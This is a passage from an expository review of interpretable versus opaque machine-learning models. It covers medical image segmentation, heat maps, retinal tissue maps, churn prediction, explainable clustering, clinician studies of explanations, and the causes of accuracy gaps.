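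As with the chest X-ray networks, most of the accuracy therefore comes from the learned features rather than the final classifier. The improvement also makes the model harder to interpret, because SAM2's features have no names, while a hand-made feature such as "edge strength within five pixels" has a meaning. The original forest was hardly readable either. Sheneman and colleagues count its importance scores as an advantage, but many of their 80 filters repeat others at different scales, and such correlated variables can distort the scores.

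### Checking an outline by eye

Opacity matters less when a model outlines something in an image than when it predicts a risk. A doctor told that a patient has a 21% risk of death cannot see whether the figure is right, but can see that an outline is wrong if it cuts through the middle of a tumour. If a person checks and corrects every outline, an explanation of how the network drew it adds little.

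This safeguard is weaker where borders are faint, because a reviewer then has little basis for rejecting a plausible outline. *Automatic uterus segmentation in transvaginal ultrasound using U-Net and nnU-Net* reports an average Dice score of up to 0.97 for nnU-Net, but the network made errors where the lower border of the uterus was unclear.

Some volumes are also too large to review. Seifi and colleagues segmented a plankton cell in a stack of 3,598 slices and checked the result against manual outlines on seven. Reviewing the whole stack at one minute per slice would take 60 hours. The average Dice score on the seven slices was 0.88 for the photosynthetic structures but only 0.58 for the mitochondria of the captured algae. Checking seven slices could easily have missed a fault confined to a hundred neighbouring slices.

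Small errors in an outline can matter if another program uses it. To map a network of blood vessels, Rozak and colleagues reduced each vessel to a line through its centre, and bumps on a vessel's surface produced false branches. They therefore chose between models mainly by the distance between predicted and true surfaces, not by the Dice score.

### Heat maps and uncertainty maps

A heat map can show which parts of an image influenced an outline. Grad-CAM makes such a map by tracing a score back to a network's feature maps. A segmentation network has a score for every pixel, so the user first selects some pixels, such as those inside one outline, and adds up their scores.

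A heatmap is expected to highlight the object itself, so it is useful mainly for showing whether anything outside the object affected the result. Heat outside the object is not necessarily a sign of a shortcut. The mitochondria in the breast cancer cells look so much like their surroundings that a program has to use the wider context to find them.

The tests of faithfulness for chest X-rays also apply here. A heat map should change when someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and altering a highlighted area should alter the outline. Suppose a network marks 400 pixels as tumour, and the heat map highlights a patch outside them. If replacing that patch with ordinary tissue removes 150 pixels from the outline, while replacing other patches of the same size removes about 10, the network probably relied on the highlighted patch. The altered image must still look realistic.

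An uncertainty map instead shows where the outline might be wrong. Rozak and colleagues ran their network 20 times on each image, switching off a random 10% of its weights each time, and calculated the average and spread of each pixel's 20 probabilities. If a pixel gets 0.9 in half the runs and 0.1 in the others, its average is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.4. A pixel that gets 0.5 in every run has the same average but a standard deviation of zero, so a map of the spread alone would show it as certain, even though a probability of 0.5 leaves its class undecided.

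Researchers can test an uncertainty map against reference outlines. Of the pixels given an 80% probability of belonging to the object, about 80% should lie inside its outline, which is the same calibration test as for a predicted risk. Uncertainty should also be higher for wrongly classified pixels than for correct ones, and the AUC measures how often it is. A map that passes both tests can still miss some mistakes, because all the runs may share the same error.

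### A tissue map between the eye scan and the diagnosis

A doctor can check an outline, but not so easily a diagnosis based on it. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, separated the two steps. Their system, from the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, reads three-dimensional scans of the retina:

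1. A segmentation network, a three-dimensional U-Net, labels every point in the scan as one of 15 classes, including healthy layers, signs of disease such as fluid, and flaws in the image.
2. A classification network sees only this tissue map. It gives a probability for each diagnosis and recommends urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only.

To train the segmentation network, people outlined the tissues in about three of the 128 slices in each of 877 scans. The classification network trained on tissue maps of 14,884 scans with known diagnoses. The final system uses five copies of each network and combines their results.

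The test covered 997 other patients, whose later medical records showed what the right referral would have been. The system was wrong for 5.5% of them. Using only the scan, the two best of eight specialists and optometrists were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%. Chance could easily explain the difference between these two and the system, but the other six did significantly worse. When they also had a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes, five of the eight did about as well as the system. The system never recommended only observation for a patient who needed urgent referral.

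De Fauw and colleagues also trained a network to go directly from the scan to the referral, and its error rate was also 5.5%. The readable middle step therefore did not measurably increase errors, though a test of this size could have missed a difference of a percentage point. The knee X-ray models limited to ten named findings gave a similar result. Eye specialists diagnose these diseases largely from the shape and position of tissues, so a map of the tissues keeps most of the information needed for diagnosis. De Fauw and colleagues warn that the design may not suit diagnoses that depend on information missing from such a map.

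The middle step proved useful when the researchers tried a scanner from another manufacturer. The error rate on 116 patients rose to 46.6%, and the tissue maps showed why. The segmentation network had mistaken the unfamiliar appearance of the tissues for extra layers of the retina. Its five copies also produced five very different maps, a warning sign that could be seen without knowing the correct diagnosis. The researchers retrained only the segmentation network, adding 152 partly outlined scans from the new scanner, and the error rate fell to 3.4%. With a network that went straight from scan to referral, they would have seen only wrong referrals, and they would have needed new scans with known diagnoses to retrain it.

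This system is still only partly interpretable. The classification network is a black box, so a doctor who agrees with the tissue map may not know why the recommendation is "urgent" rather than "semi-urgent". Information can also leak through the map, as it can through named findings, if the exact shape of an outline reflects something the labels do not describe. The design limits this leakage by giving each point a single label instead of a set of probabilities. The segmentation network also never trained on the diagnoses, so they could not influence its maps.

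### Dividing customers before predicting who will leave

Companies often want to predict *churn*, meaning which customers will leave. *A new hybrid classification algorithm for customer churn prediction* (De Caigny, Coussement and De Bock, 2018) combines two readable models to do this. Its *logit leaf model* uses a small decision tree to divide customers into groups, then fits a separate logistic regression in each group.

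Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tree separates customers of less than a year from the rest:

- New customers: score = −1 + 0.5 × complaints
- Other customers: score = −3 + 0.1 × complaints

With two complaints, a new customer has a score of 0 and a 50% risk of leaving, while an established customer has a score of −2.8 and a 6% risk. Each complaint multiplies the odds of leaving by 1.65 for new customers but only by 1.11 for established ones. A single logistic regression would miss this difference unless the analyst added a term for it, and a single tree would need many splits to represent the steady effect of complaints.

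De Caigny and colleagues compared the logit leaf model with others on fourteen churn data sets, using the AUC and the *top decile lift*. The lift is the share of customers who leave among the tenth with the highest predicted risk, divided by the share who leave among all customers. If 20% of that tenth leave but only 5% of all customers do, the lift is 4. This measure suits a company that can afford special offers for only a tenth of its customers. The logit leaf model did significantly better than logistic regression or a decision tree alone, and at least as well as random forests.

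This agrees with the churn data in TabArena, where an explainable boosting machine also beat a random forest and plain logistic regression was far less accurate. On such data, ordinary regression can lose a lot of accuracy that a more flexible readable model can recover. The evidence that people find the logit leaf model easy to understand is weaker because it comes from one case study. Splitting the data also leaves fewer customers for each regression. If 10,000 customers fall into five equal groups and 5% leave, each regression has only about 100 departures, enough for ten variables by the usual guideline.

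An offer would not keep every customer who is likely to leave. In *Uplift modeling and its implications for B2B customer churn prediction*, De Caigny, Coussement and colleagues adapted the logit leaf model to predict the effect of contacting a customer, and applied it to 6,432 customers of a European software company.

### The price of describing clusters with a tree

Marketers often have no outcome to predict and just want groups of similar customers. Two standard methods of *clustering* choose k centres and assign each customer to the nearest one. *K-medians* minimises the total distance between customers and their centres, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences on each variable. *K-means* minimises the sum of the squared differences instead. The borders between groups can depend on every variable at once, which makes the groups hard to describe.

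In *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, Dasgupta, Frost and colleagues (2020) asked how much worse the groups become if a small tree has to define them. Each split uses a threshold on one variable, and each of the k leaves is one group, so describing a group takes at most k − 1 variables. The *price of explainability* is the largest possible ratio, over all datasets, of the cost of the best such tree to the cost of the best unrestricted clustering.

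Suppose a company offers five services. Five customers each use only one service, and another five each use all but one, with a different service in each case. The natural groups are light users, with a centre at "no services", and heavy users, with a centre at "all five". Every customer differs from their group's centre on one service, which makes 10 differences in total. A tree with two leaves can split the customers on only one service. Whichever service is used, each group contains four customers of one kind and one of the other. The four each differ from the centre on one service and the fifth differs on four, so each group has 4 + 4 = 8 differences. The total is 16, or 1.6 times as many as in the natural grouping.

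Dasgupta and colleagues proved that for two clusters, this ratio is at most 2 for k-medians and 4 for k-means. They also showed that training an ordinary decision tree to imitate a good clustering can produce clusters that are arbitrarily worse. In their example, two groups of 500 points lie side by side, with two outliers far above, one over each group. The best three clusters are the two large groups and the pair of outliers. An ordinary tree first separates left from right, because that sorts nearly all the points correctly. But this also separates the outliers, and with only one split remaining, one of them must share a cluster with points from a large group. The resulting error grows without limit as the outliers move further away.

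Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, nearly settled the question for k-medians. They analysed a simple method that starts from an ordinary clustering and makes random cuts, each of which must separate at least two centres, until every centre has its own leaf. On average, the resulting tree costs at most

1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1))

times as much as the original clustering. The limit is 2 for two groups, 3.1 for five, 3.8 for ten and 6.2 for a hundred.

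The fractions come from the risk of cutting a customer off from the nearest centre. Suppose that centre is at distance 1 and the others are at a large distance D, each in the direction of a different variable. A random cut is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one, so with m distant centres left, the chance that the next cut removes the near one is about 1/(mD). The customer's distance then becomes about D, so this step adds about D × 1/(mD) = 1/m to the expected distance. Adding these terms as m falls from k − 1 to 1 gives the sum in brackets, and the 1 in front is the original distance. The hard part of the proof was showing that no other arrangement of centres is worse.

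No method of building the tree could do much better in the worst case. Gupta and colleagues constructed data for which the total distance from customers to their cluster centres is at least about ln k times as large with any tree as with the best clustering, and for large k the upper limit on this ratio is also close to ln k. For k-means, earlier researchers had shown that the worst-case ratio grows at least in proportion to k, and Gupta and colleagues proved that it grows at most in proportion to k ln ln k. The ratio is higher for k-means because it squares the distances, so a few badly misplaced customers add much more to the total.

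These theorems prove that requiring a readable description can make the groups worse, but they concern the worst possible data and only one kind of description. In the example with five services, the rule "uses at least three services" recovers the natural groups exactly. It is as easy to read as a tree with one split, but no such tree can express it.

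## Clinicians and other users who are shown explanations

Many people expect explanations to help users judge predictions that, unlike an outline, they cannot check by eye. Whether explanations help depends on their purpose, and there are at least four:

- *Debugging*: a developer or auditor looks for faults in a model.
- *Trust*: a user decides whether to rely on a particular prediction.
- *Appeal*: a person affected by a decision looks for grounds to contest it.
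- *Learning*: someone wants to find out more about the disease or the market that the model describes.

Most experiments with users concern trust. An explanation helps with trust only if it leads people to follow correct predictions more often or wrong ones less often. If it just makes the model more convincing, the model's mistakes will do more harm.

### Heat maps and biased advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, tested heat maps on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read online descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each description, they judged separately whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

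The clinicians assessed the first two patients without advice, and their baseline accuracy was 73%. They saw an AI model's predictions for the next six patients and advice from an imaginary colleague for the last. The researchers randomly chose 226 clinicians to see a heat map of the X-ray with the AI predictions, while the other 231 saw only the predictions.

Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reports these changes from the baseline, in percentage points:

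| Advice | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Biased advice without heat maps lowered accuracy to about 62%, mainly because clinicians diagnosed diseases patients did not have. Adding heat maps recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy. Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, had expected clinicians to notice that the maps highlighted the wrong places, but concluded that the maps had "seemingly no effect" on their overreliance.

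At face value, the figures still slightly favour heat maps. If a share p of the predictions is biased, the average change in accuracy with heat maps is 4.4 × (1 − p) − 9.1 × p, which is positive when p is below 33%. Without heat maps, the limit is 20%. But these limits depend on small differences between the two groups, and a hospital does not know in advance how often its model is biased.

The maps probably failed partly because a clinician who saw bright ribs still had to guess that the model was using bone density as a sign of age. Radiologists might have done better, and clinicians may take more care over real patients than over an online survey. But the researchers chose faults they considered obvious, and real ones are often subtler. Chapagai and colleagues had found in computational tests that heat maps are poor at warning of errors, and the result was much the same when people looked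 at the maps.

### Later studies of clinicians

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) found a clearer benefit from explanations. In the study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with AI predictions alone and with predictions plus explanations. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless lesions they identified correctly, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But not all of the dermatologists benefited: 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

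This does not contradict the result for biased advice, because accuracy can rise even if people catch fewer of a model's mistakes. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases. Without explanations, doctors accept 80 of the 90 correct predictions and reject 5 of the 10 wrong ones. If they make the right decision each time they do either, they get 85 cases right. Explanations might make them more trusting, so that they accept 85 correct predictions but reject only 3 wrong ones. They would then get 88 cases right, while missing 7 of the model's mistakes instead of 5.

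*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) examined correct and wrong predictions separately. Participants identified genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, first alone and then with AI. Correct predictions led many of them to replace a wrong answer with the right one, while wrong predictions either had no significant effect or misled them. The pattern was similar with and without explanations. Participants' confidence fell after wrong predictions, by 0.154 with explanations and 0.056 without, and rose after correct ones, by 0.409 with explanations and 0.296 without. The differences between having and not having explanations are very uncertain, however, and did not clearly lead to better diagnoses.

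Researchers can test whether clinicians use the content of an explanation by changing it while keeping the advice the same. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes such a test. For ten patients, the researchers kept the recommended insulin dose but shuffled the reasons, giving each variable the contribution of another, without telling the clinicians. A clinician who responds to false reasons in the same way as to true ones cannot be checking them. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) describes a study that instead varied the advice between safe and dangerous while keeping each patient's explanations identical, so physicians could not have told from the explanations alone whether the advice was safe.

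### A readable formula for apartment prices

Supporters of interpretable models could reply that heat maps are the wrong kind of explanation and that people would do better with a readable formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018; final version 2021).

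Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression that used either two variables or eight. Some people saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model. The two-variable version added $350,000 to its predicted price for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

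In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-variable formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-variable black box, even though following it would have helped. On ordinary apartments, people with a model did better than people without one but worse than the model alone.

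The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, however small the apartment is, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The second experiment found the same result with prices divided by ten, which rules out unfamiliar New York prices as the cause.

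Two changes to the procedure removed the harm. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model. The researchers then measured the *weight of advice*, which is how far people moved towards the model:

weight = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who moves from $800,000 to $1,000,000 after seeing a prediction of $1,200,000 has a weight of 0.5, because they moved half of the way to the prediction. Weights did not differ significantly between the two-variable formula and the eight-variable black box, and people who saw a formula were no longer worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth experiment, participants no longer made a first estimate, and those who saw a formula were again worse at correcting its mistakes unless they were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

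Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the odd apartment because the weights overloaded them with information. This fits the poor results of the eight-variable formula, which was the hardest to use in the first two experiments. That formula also gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, because that number overlaps with the number of bedrooms. Some participants may have mistaken the negative weight for an error. The study tested only one simple model on people with no special training. A doctor who uses the same risk formula every week might learn where it fails.

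### Teachers, estate agents and four models

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, asked whether people find interpretable models easier to understand than black boxes. One set of models predicted which Portuguese students would fail their final year. Another predicted which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, to help tax assessors choose which to inspect. The researchers recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 in property. Each person used one interpretable model (a linear regression or a decision tree) and one random forest, with or without Shapley values.

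Participants had to predict a model's output for one student or house and name the variable that mattered most to the model overall. They did not do significantly better or worse with interpretable models than with random forests on either task, in either setting, but they rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Participants who saw the tree did worst on the second task. In the school setting, 78% of them named the right variable, compared with 96% of those who saw a random forest with Shapley values. Many tree users chose a variable from the top or bottom of the diagram, although the instructions identified the important variables.

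That last detail also weakens the study's main conclusion. Everyone saw the overall importance of each variable, including people who used a random forest without Shapley values, so every black box came with some explanation. The study therefore compared a short summary with the same summary plus a formula or diagram. The results support the idea that extra detail can confuse people, but they do not show that people understand a random forest as well as a small tree. The tasks also did not test whether users could spot a wrong prediction.

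Bell and colleagues suggest that a black box can be both the most accurate model and the easiest to understand, but their accuracy figures do not quite support this. Because assessors can inspect a quarter of the houses, the researchers measured what share of the top-ranked quarter sold above the price threshold. That share was 85% for XGBoost, a form of boosted trees, and 78% for the best interpretable model. However, participants saw a random forest instead of XGBoost, and it scored 78%, the same as the decision tree. On the student data, XGBoost and logistic regression tied at 77%.

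### Arguments against requiring explanations

If explanations do so little for users, perhaps nobody should require them. Alex John London's comparison of black-box models with medical treatments supports this view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Convincing theories have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, believing this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials proved them wrong. London concludes that hospitals should choose models by their tested accuracy and use each one only for the decision it was tested on.

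London applies this to the asthma rule. In his view, the models correctly predicted deaths under normal care, and the mistake would have been to use them to decide whom to send home. He is right, but nobody could ethically have tested that use, and reading the rule revealed the danger without putting anyone at risk.

In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue that post hoc explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how a black box works. Two nearly identical patients can get very different explanations, and an approximate explanation can mislead people investigating a mistake. They want regulators to rely more on clinical trials and less on explanations.

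Babic and colleagues themselves point out a weakness in the appeal to trials. Most AI medical devices on the American market in 2021 had reached it through a route that requires similarity to an existing device but usually no clinical trial. Aspirin and lithium at least had a long record of use in patients. The comparison with drugs therefore supports using a black box that has passed a good trial, but not one that has only performed well on stored records.

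The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues made a related argument in 2021. According to Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Ghassemi's group accepts explanations of a model's general behaviour but not of single predictions, because users too often have to judge explanations of single predictions by intuition. For example, if a heat map highlighted the ribs of one 85-year-old patient, a doctor could think of several harmless reasons. But if the maps highlighted the ribs of 45 out of 50 patients over 80 and only 2 out of 50 younger ones, an auditor would have good reason to suspect that the model was detecting age.

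Ghassemi also found that doctors' reports of their own trust can be misleading. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes an experiment in which experts rated advice as less reliable if they believed it came from AI, but let it influence them just as much. Ghassemi would rather tell doctors when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data included few patients like theirs. The warning about unusual apartments worked similarly and is the only measure in these experiments that clearly helped people correct a model's mistakes.

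### Replies in favour of explanations

Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection to explaining single predictions applies mainly to images. A pixel has no meaning of its own, but a doctor can judge whether blood glucose is a sensible reason for a prediction, or notice that a model has ignored a worrying test result. This is a fair objection to judging all explanations by heat maps. But even when the variables are meaningful, users have to notice that something needs checking. The apartment study used variables that everyone understands, and people who saw the formula still missed its mistake.

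Cinà and colleagues also argue for both testing and explaining models. Trials are slow and expensive, so developers can save time and protect patients by discarding models whose explanations are implausible before a trial begins. They add that hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines, because someone has to recognise when the machine fails, and they propose training users of explanations in the same way. Such training may work, but the experiments above did not test it.

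Blackman and Veerapen find the case against black boxes compelling when a system makes the final decision on its own, but not for medical AI in general. Their view is reasonable if the clinician is a good safeguard. But the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study were free to ignore the biased models, and their accuracy still fell by about ten points.

Patients already consent to drugs whose mechanism is unknown, provided that a doctor tells them the likely benefits and risks. This weakens the argument that patients cannot consent to a decision nobody can explain to them. For an AI prediction, the equivalent information is that a model was involved, how often it is wrong for similar patients, and what the alternatives are. A doctor can give all of this without explaining the individual prediction. Patients do need to know what a recommendation aims to achieve, since a model that ranks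 treatments by survival may not suit someone who cares more about avoiding side effects.

Doctors are also responsible for their decisions and may have to defend them later. Hatherley and colleagues argue that even approximate explanations can help clinicians justify decisions they make with AI. But a plausible heat map is a poor defence if it would have looked equally plausible for a wrong prediction. Investigators trying to find the cause of a mistake are better off with the exact model and the patient's data, which let them change one input at a time and see how the prediction changes.

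### Debugging, appeal and learning

The evidence for explanations is much stronger for debugging than for trust. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from their own model's weights that it overvalued bathrooms, and designed an apartment to expose the fault. Their participants saw the same weights and missed the fault. DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps to find the markers on COVID-19 X-rays, and De Fauw and colleagues used tissue maps to see why their system failed on a new scanner. These researchers were looking for faults, could compare many cases, and could test a suspicion by changing the data or the model. A clinician with one patient and a few minutes can do very little of this.

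A person appealing a decision often knows something that the model's owner does not. Glenn Rodríguez could see that one answer on his COMPAS form was wrong, but he needed to know how much that answer mattered. A faithful explanation of a single decision is useful to someone in his position, even if it would not help a judge or a lender notice mistakes. The evidence for this comes from cases like his, because user experiments have mostly asked people to judge predictions about someone else.

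Babic and colleagues accept a stronger requirement when a decision allocates a scarce resource. If a model's estimate of kidney damage determines who gets one of a few dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model with rules fixed in advance, even if it is somewhat less accurate, so that patients could argue about the rules before anyone applied them. This argument for giving up some accuracy is based on fairness and does not depend on whether explanations improve predictions.

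Some evidence suggests that people learn from a readable model. In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate each apartment's price just before seeing the model's prediction. People who had seen the two-variable formula for earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the model's, apparently because they had learned its weights. But someone who learns a formula also learns its mistakes, such as adding $350,000 for every bathroom. Even an accurate formula describes only associations, so an owner who adds a bathroom because of it may not get the money back.

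## Why the accuracy gap differs from case to case

This table compares the best interpretable and best opaque models in each case. Figures are AUCs unless marked otherwise, and a positive gap means the opaque model did better.

| Case | Data | Interpretable model | Opaque model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis deaths | 19 medical variables | One-variable regression, 15.7% errors | Random forest, 12.3% errors | 3.4 points |
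| Pneumonia deaths | 46 medical variables | Additive model with pairs, 0.858 | Boosted trees, 0.849 | −0.009 |
| Blood clots in intensive care | 86 medical variables | Logistic regression, 0.693 | TabPFN, 0.777 | 0.084 |
| Reoffending | Age, sex and criminal record | Short rule list, 66.5% correct | Random forest, no better | None |
| Home-equity loans | 23 credit variables | Two-layer additive model, 0.806 | Boosted trees, 0.800 | −0.006 |
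| Customers leaving a company | Customer records | Explainable boosting machine, 0.924 | Best single model, 0.932 | 0.008 |
| TabArena, October 2026 | Many tables | Explainable boosting machine | Tabular foundation model | Roughly 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Chest X-ray findings | Images | Patch-by-patch network, 0.902 | Ordinary network, 0.911 | 0.009 |
| Breast cancer within five years | Mammograms | AsymMirai, 0.66 | Mirai, 0.71 | 0.05 |
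| Urgency of eye referral | Retinal scans | Network with a tissue map, 5.5% errors | Direct network, 5.5% errors | None |

Medicine has both the largest gap and a negative one, so the field of application does not explain the differences. Part of the blood-clot gap may come from the choice of interpretable model, since nobody tried an additive model on those records.

### Variables that already carry meaning

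A pixel, unlike a variable such as "prior offences", has no fixed meaning, so an accurate image model has to build its own variables. All three image models in the "interpretable" column therefore begin with a network that nobody can read. Their small gaps show that the later steps can be made more readable with little loss of accuracy, but not that the whole model can.

The amount of accuracy lost in those readable steps depends on what information they leave out. The tissue map kept most of what eye specialists use, but the list of bird attributes left out useful details, and AsymMirai's comparison of the two breasts apparently does too.

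### Noise in the outcome

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) distinguishes two kinds of problems. In the first, the input determines the label, as with a photograph of a chair. In the second, the data are noisy and identical inputs can have different outcomes, since two defendants with the same record can behave differently. She argues that neural networks dominate the first kind but have not improved results on many problems of the second.

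Random noise in the outcomes narrows the accuracy gap between models. Suppose a complex model gets 98% of cases right and a simple one 90%, and noise then reverses 30% of the outcomes at random. The complex model is then right in 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 69.2% of cases and the simple one in 0.90 × 0.7 + 0.10 × 0.3 = 66.0%, so the gap falls from 8 points to 3.2. In general, noise multiplies the gap by 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the share of outcomes reversed.

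Noise also makes complicated patterns harder to learn. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe the effect in four steps:

1. Random labels make a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample.
2. Models that fit the training data closely therefore do worse on new cases.
3. An analyst who tests on held-out data notices this and switches to a simpler kind of model.
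4. Within the simpler kind, a larger fraction of the models perform almost as well as the best one.

When the researchers added random errors to the labels of four data sets, cross-validation chose shallower trees, as the third step predicts. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large sets of good models is mostly experimental. The fourth step also compares models only with the best of their own kind. Most one-split trees could be nearly as good as the best one-split tree and still be far worse than a forest. The third step is therefore better evidence that simple models can compete.

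Complex networks can do better on noisy problems, contrary to Rudin's claim. Whether a woman will develop cancer within five years is very uncertain, yet Mirai beat AsymMirai by 0.05. Foundation models also lead on TabArena, which includes noisy outcomes such as bankruptcy. In the arithmetic above, noise removes the gap completely only if ρ reaches one half, when the labels contain no information.

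### The amount of data

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) treats interpretability as a restriction on the models that training can produce. It divides a trained model's error into two parts. *Approximation error* is the error of the best model allowed. *Estimation error* is the extra error that results when limited data leads training to produce a worse one.

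Restricting the choice can never reduce approximation error, since removing models cannot improve the best one. But it can reduce estimation error, because there are fewer ways to fit chance patterns. These invented figures show both effects:

| Training cases | Interpretable models only | All models |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% + 3% = 23% | 15% + 10% = 25% |
| 50,000 | 20% + 0.3% = 20.3% | 15% + 1% = 16% |

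The first number in each sum is the approximation error and the second is the estimation error. With a hundred times more data, the estimation error falls to a tenth, which matches a standard bound that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases. The restriction raises accuracy by 2 points on the small data set and lowers it by more than 4 on the large one.

This theory allows an interpretable model to be less accurate than a black box, equally accurate or more accurate, so it is consistent with Rudin's examples. It contradicts any general claim that interpretability never reduces accuracy. It fits the finding that neural networks tended to outperform additive models on larger data sets. It applies less well to pretrained models such as TabPFN, which clearly beat regression on the blood-clot problem with the records of only 789 patients.

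Dziugaite and colleagues also describe how an accurate, readable model can exist but take too much computing time to find. Suppose the right answer is a short formula of the form "(A and not B) or (C and D) or (E and F)". Finding an accurate formula with three such parts is intractable in general, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. A program can instead learn a long list of conditions that must all hold, each of the form "A or C or E". With 20 yes-or-no variables, there are 64,000 possible conditions to choose from. The resulting model can be just as accurate, but it may be too long to read.

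### Variables that interact

Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In the extreme case, neither has any effect on average. Suppose, as an invented example, that patients have a disease if exactly one of two hormones is high:

| Hormone A | Hormone B | Patients | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 100 | No |
| Low | High | 100 | Yes |
| High | Low | 100 | Yes |
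| High | High | 100 | No |

An additive model with one curve per hormone calculates

score = baseline + f(A) + g(B)

and predicts disease if the score is above zero. To classify everyone correctly, it must give both healthy groups a negative score and both ill groups a positive one. But the scores of the two healthy groups add up to

2 × baseline + f(low) + f(high) + g(low) + g(high)

and so do the scores of the two ill groups. The same total cannot be both negative and positive, so the model must get at least one group wrong, whatever the shape of its curves. In practice it would do even worse. Half the patients with high hormone A are ill, and so are half of those with low hormone A, so training would leave both curves flat. Everyone would get a risk of 50%, and the AUC would be 0.5.

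A single pair term solves the problem. If it adds 3 when exactly one hormone is high and subtracts 3 otherwise, with a baseline of zero, the predicted risks are 95% and 5%. A doctor can read this term as a table with four cells, so an interaction between two variables is no reason to use a black box. Black-box models have an advantage when the outcome depends on many variables at once, as in the odd-or-even test with eight variables, or when so many pairs matter that nobody could read all the terms.

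A tree with three splits can also represent the hormone pattern exactly, but the usual method of growing trees may miss it, because neither hormone looks useful as a first split. Rudin thinks this method explains part of the trade-off Breiman saw, and points out that newer programs can find the best small tree within seconds or minutes.

In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) considers checkerboard patterns like this one extremely rare in real data. The pneumonia results are consistent with his view, because adding ten pair terms raised the additive model's AUC only from 0.854 to 0.858.

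### The Rashomon set argument

Rudin's hypothesis that a simple model probably exists wherever many models predict well has a mathematical version. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as

all models f in F with L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ

where L is the average loss on the training data, such as the error rate, and θ is a chosen tolerance. If the best model has an error rate of 30% and θ is 1 percentage point, the set contains every model with an error rate of 31% or less. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of all models in F that belong to the set.

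The argument treats each model as a point in a space where similar models lie close together. If simple models are scattered throughout the space, a large enough region of good models must contain some of them. The theorem requires three conditions:

- Every good complex model has a simple model within some small distance δ.
- The loss is smooth, so that models a small distance apart have similar losses.
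- The Rashomon set is large enough to hold several separate balls of radius δ. Each ball then contains at least one simple model.

A cruder version of the argument treats the simple models as a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of all models are good and 500 are simple, the chance that no simple model is good is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Semenova and colleagues call this random sampling artificial, and their measurements show that it can explain little. On real data, the shares of good models that they classed as large were around 10⁻³⁷%. At that share, getting the chance down to 0.7% would require about 5 × 10³⁹ simple models. The theorem therefore depends mainly on the condition that simple models lie close to the good ones. The hormone example violates that condition, because no sum of single curves comes close to the right answer.

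The researchers compared five standard methods, including logistic regression and random forests, on 38 data sets. Wherever the Rashomon ratio was large, the methods performed within about 5 percentage points of each other, but they sometimes did so where the ratio was small, too. The study used a tolerance θ of 5 points, which is wider than the forest's whole lead in the hepatitis data. Models that it counts as "almost equally good" could therefore differ by an amount that matters to patients.

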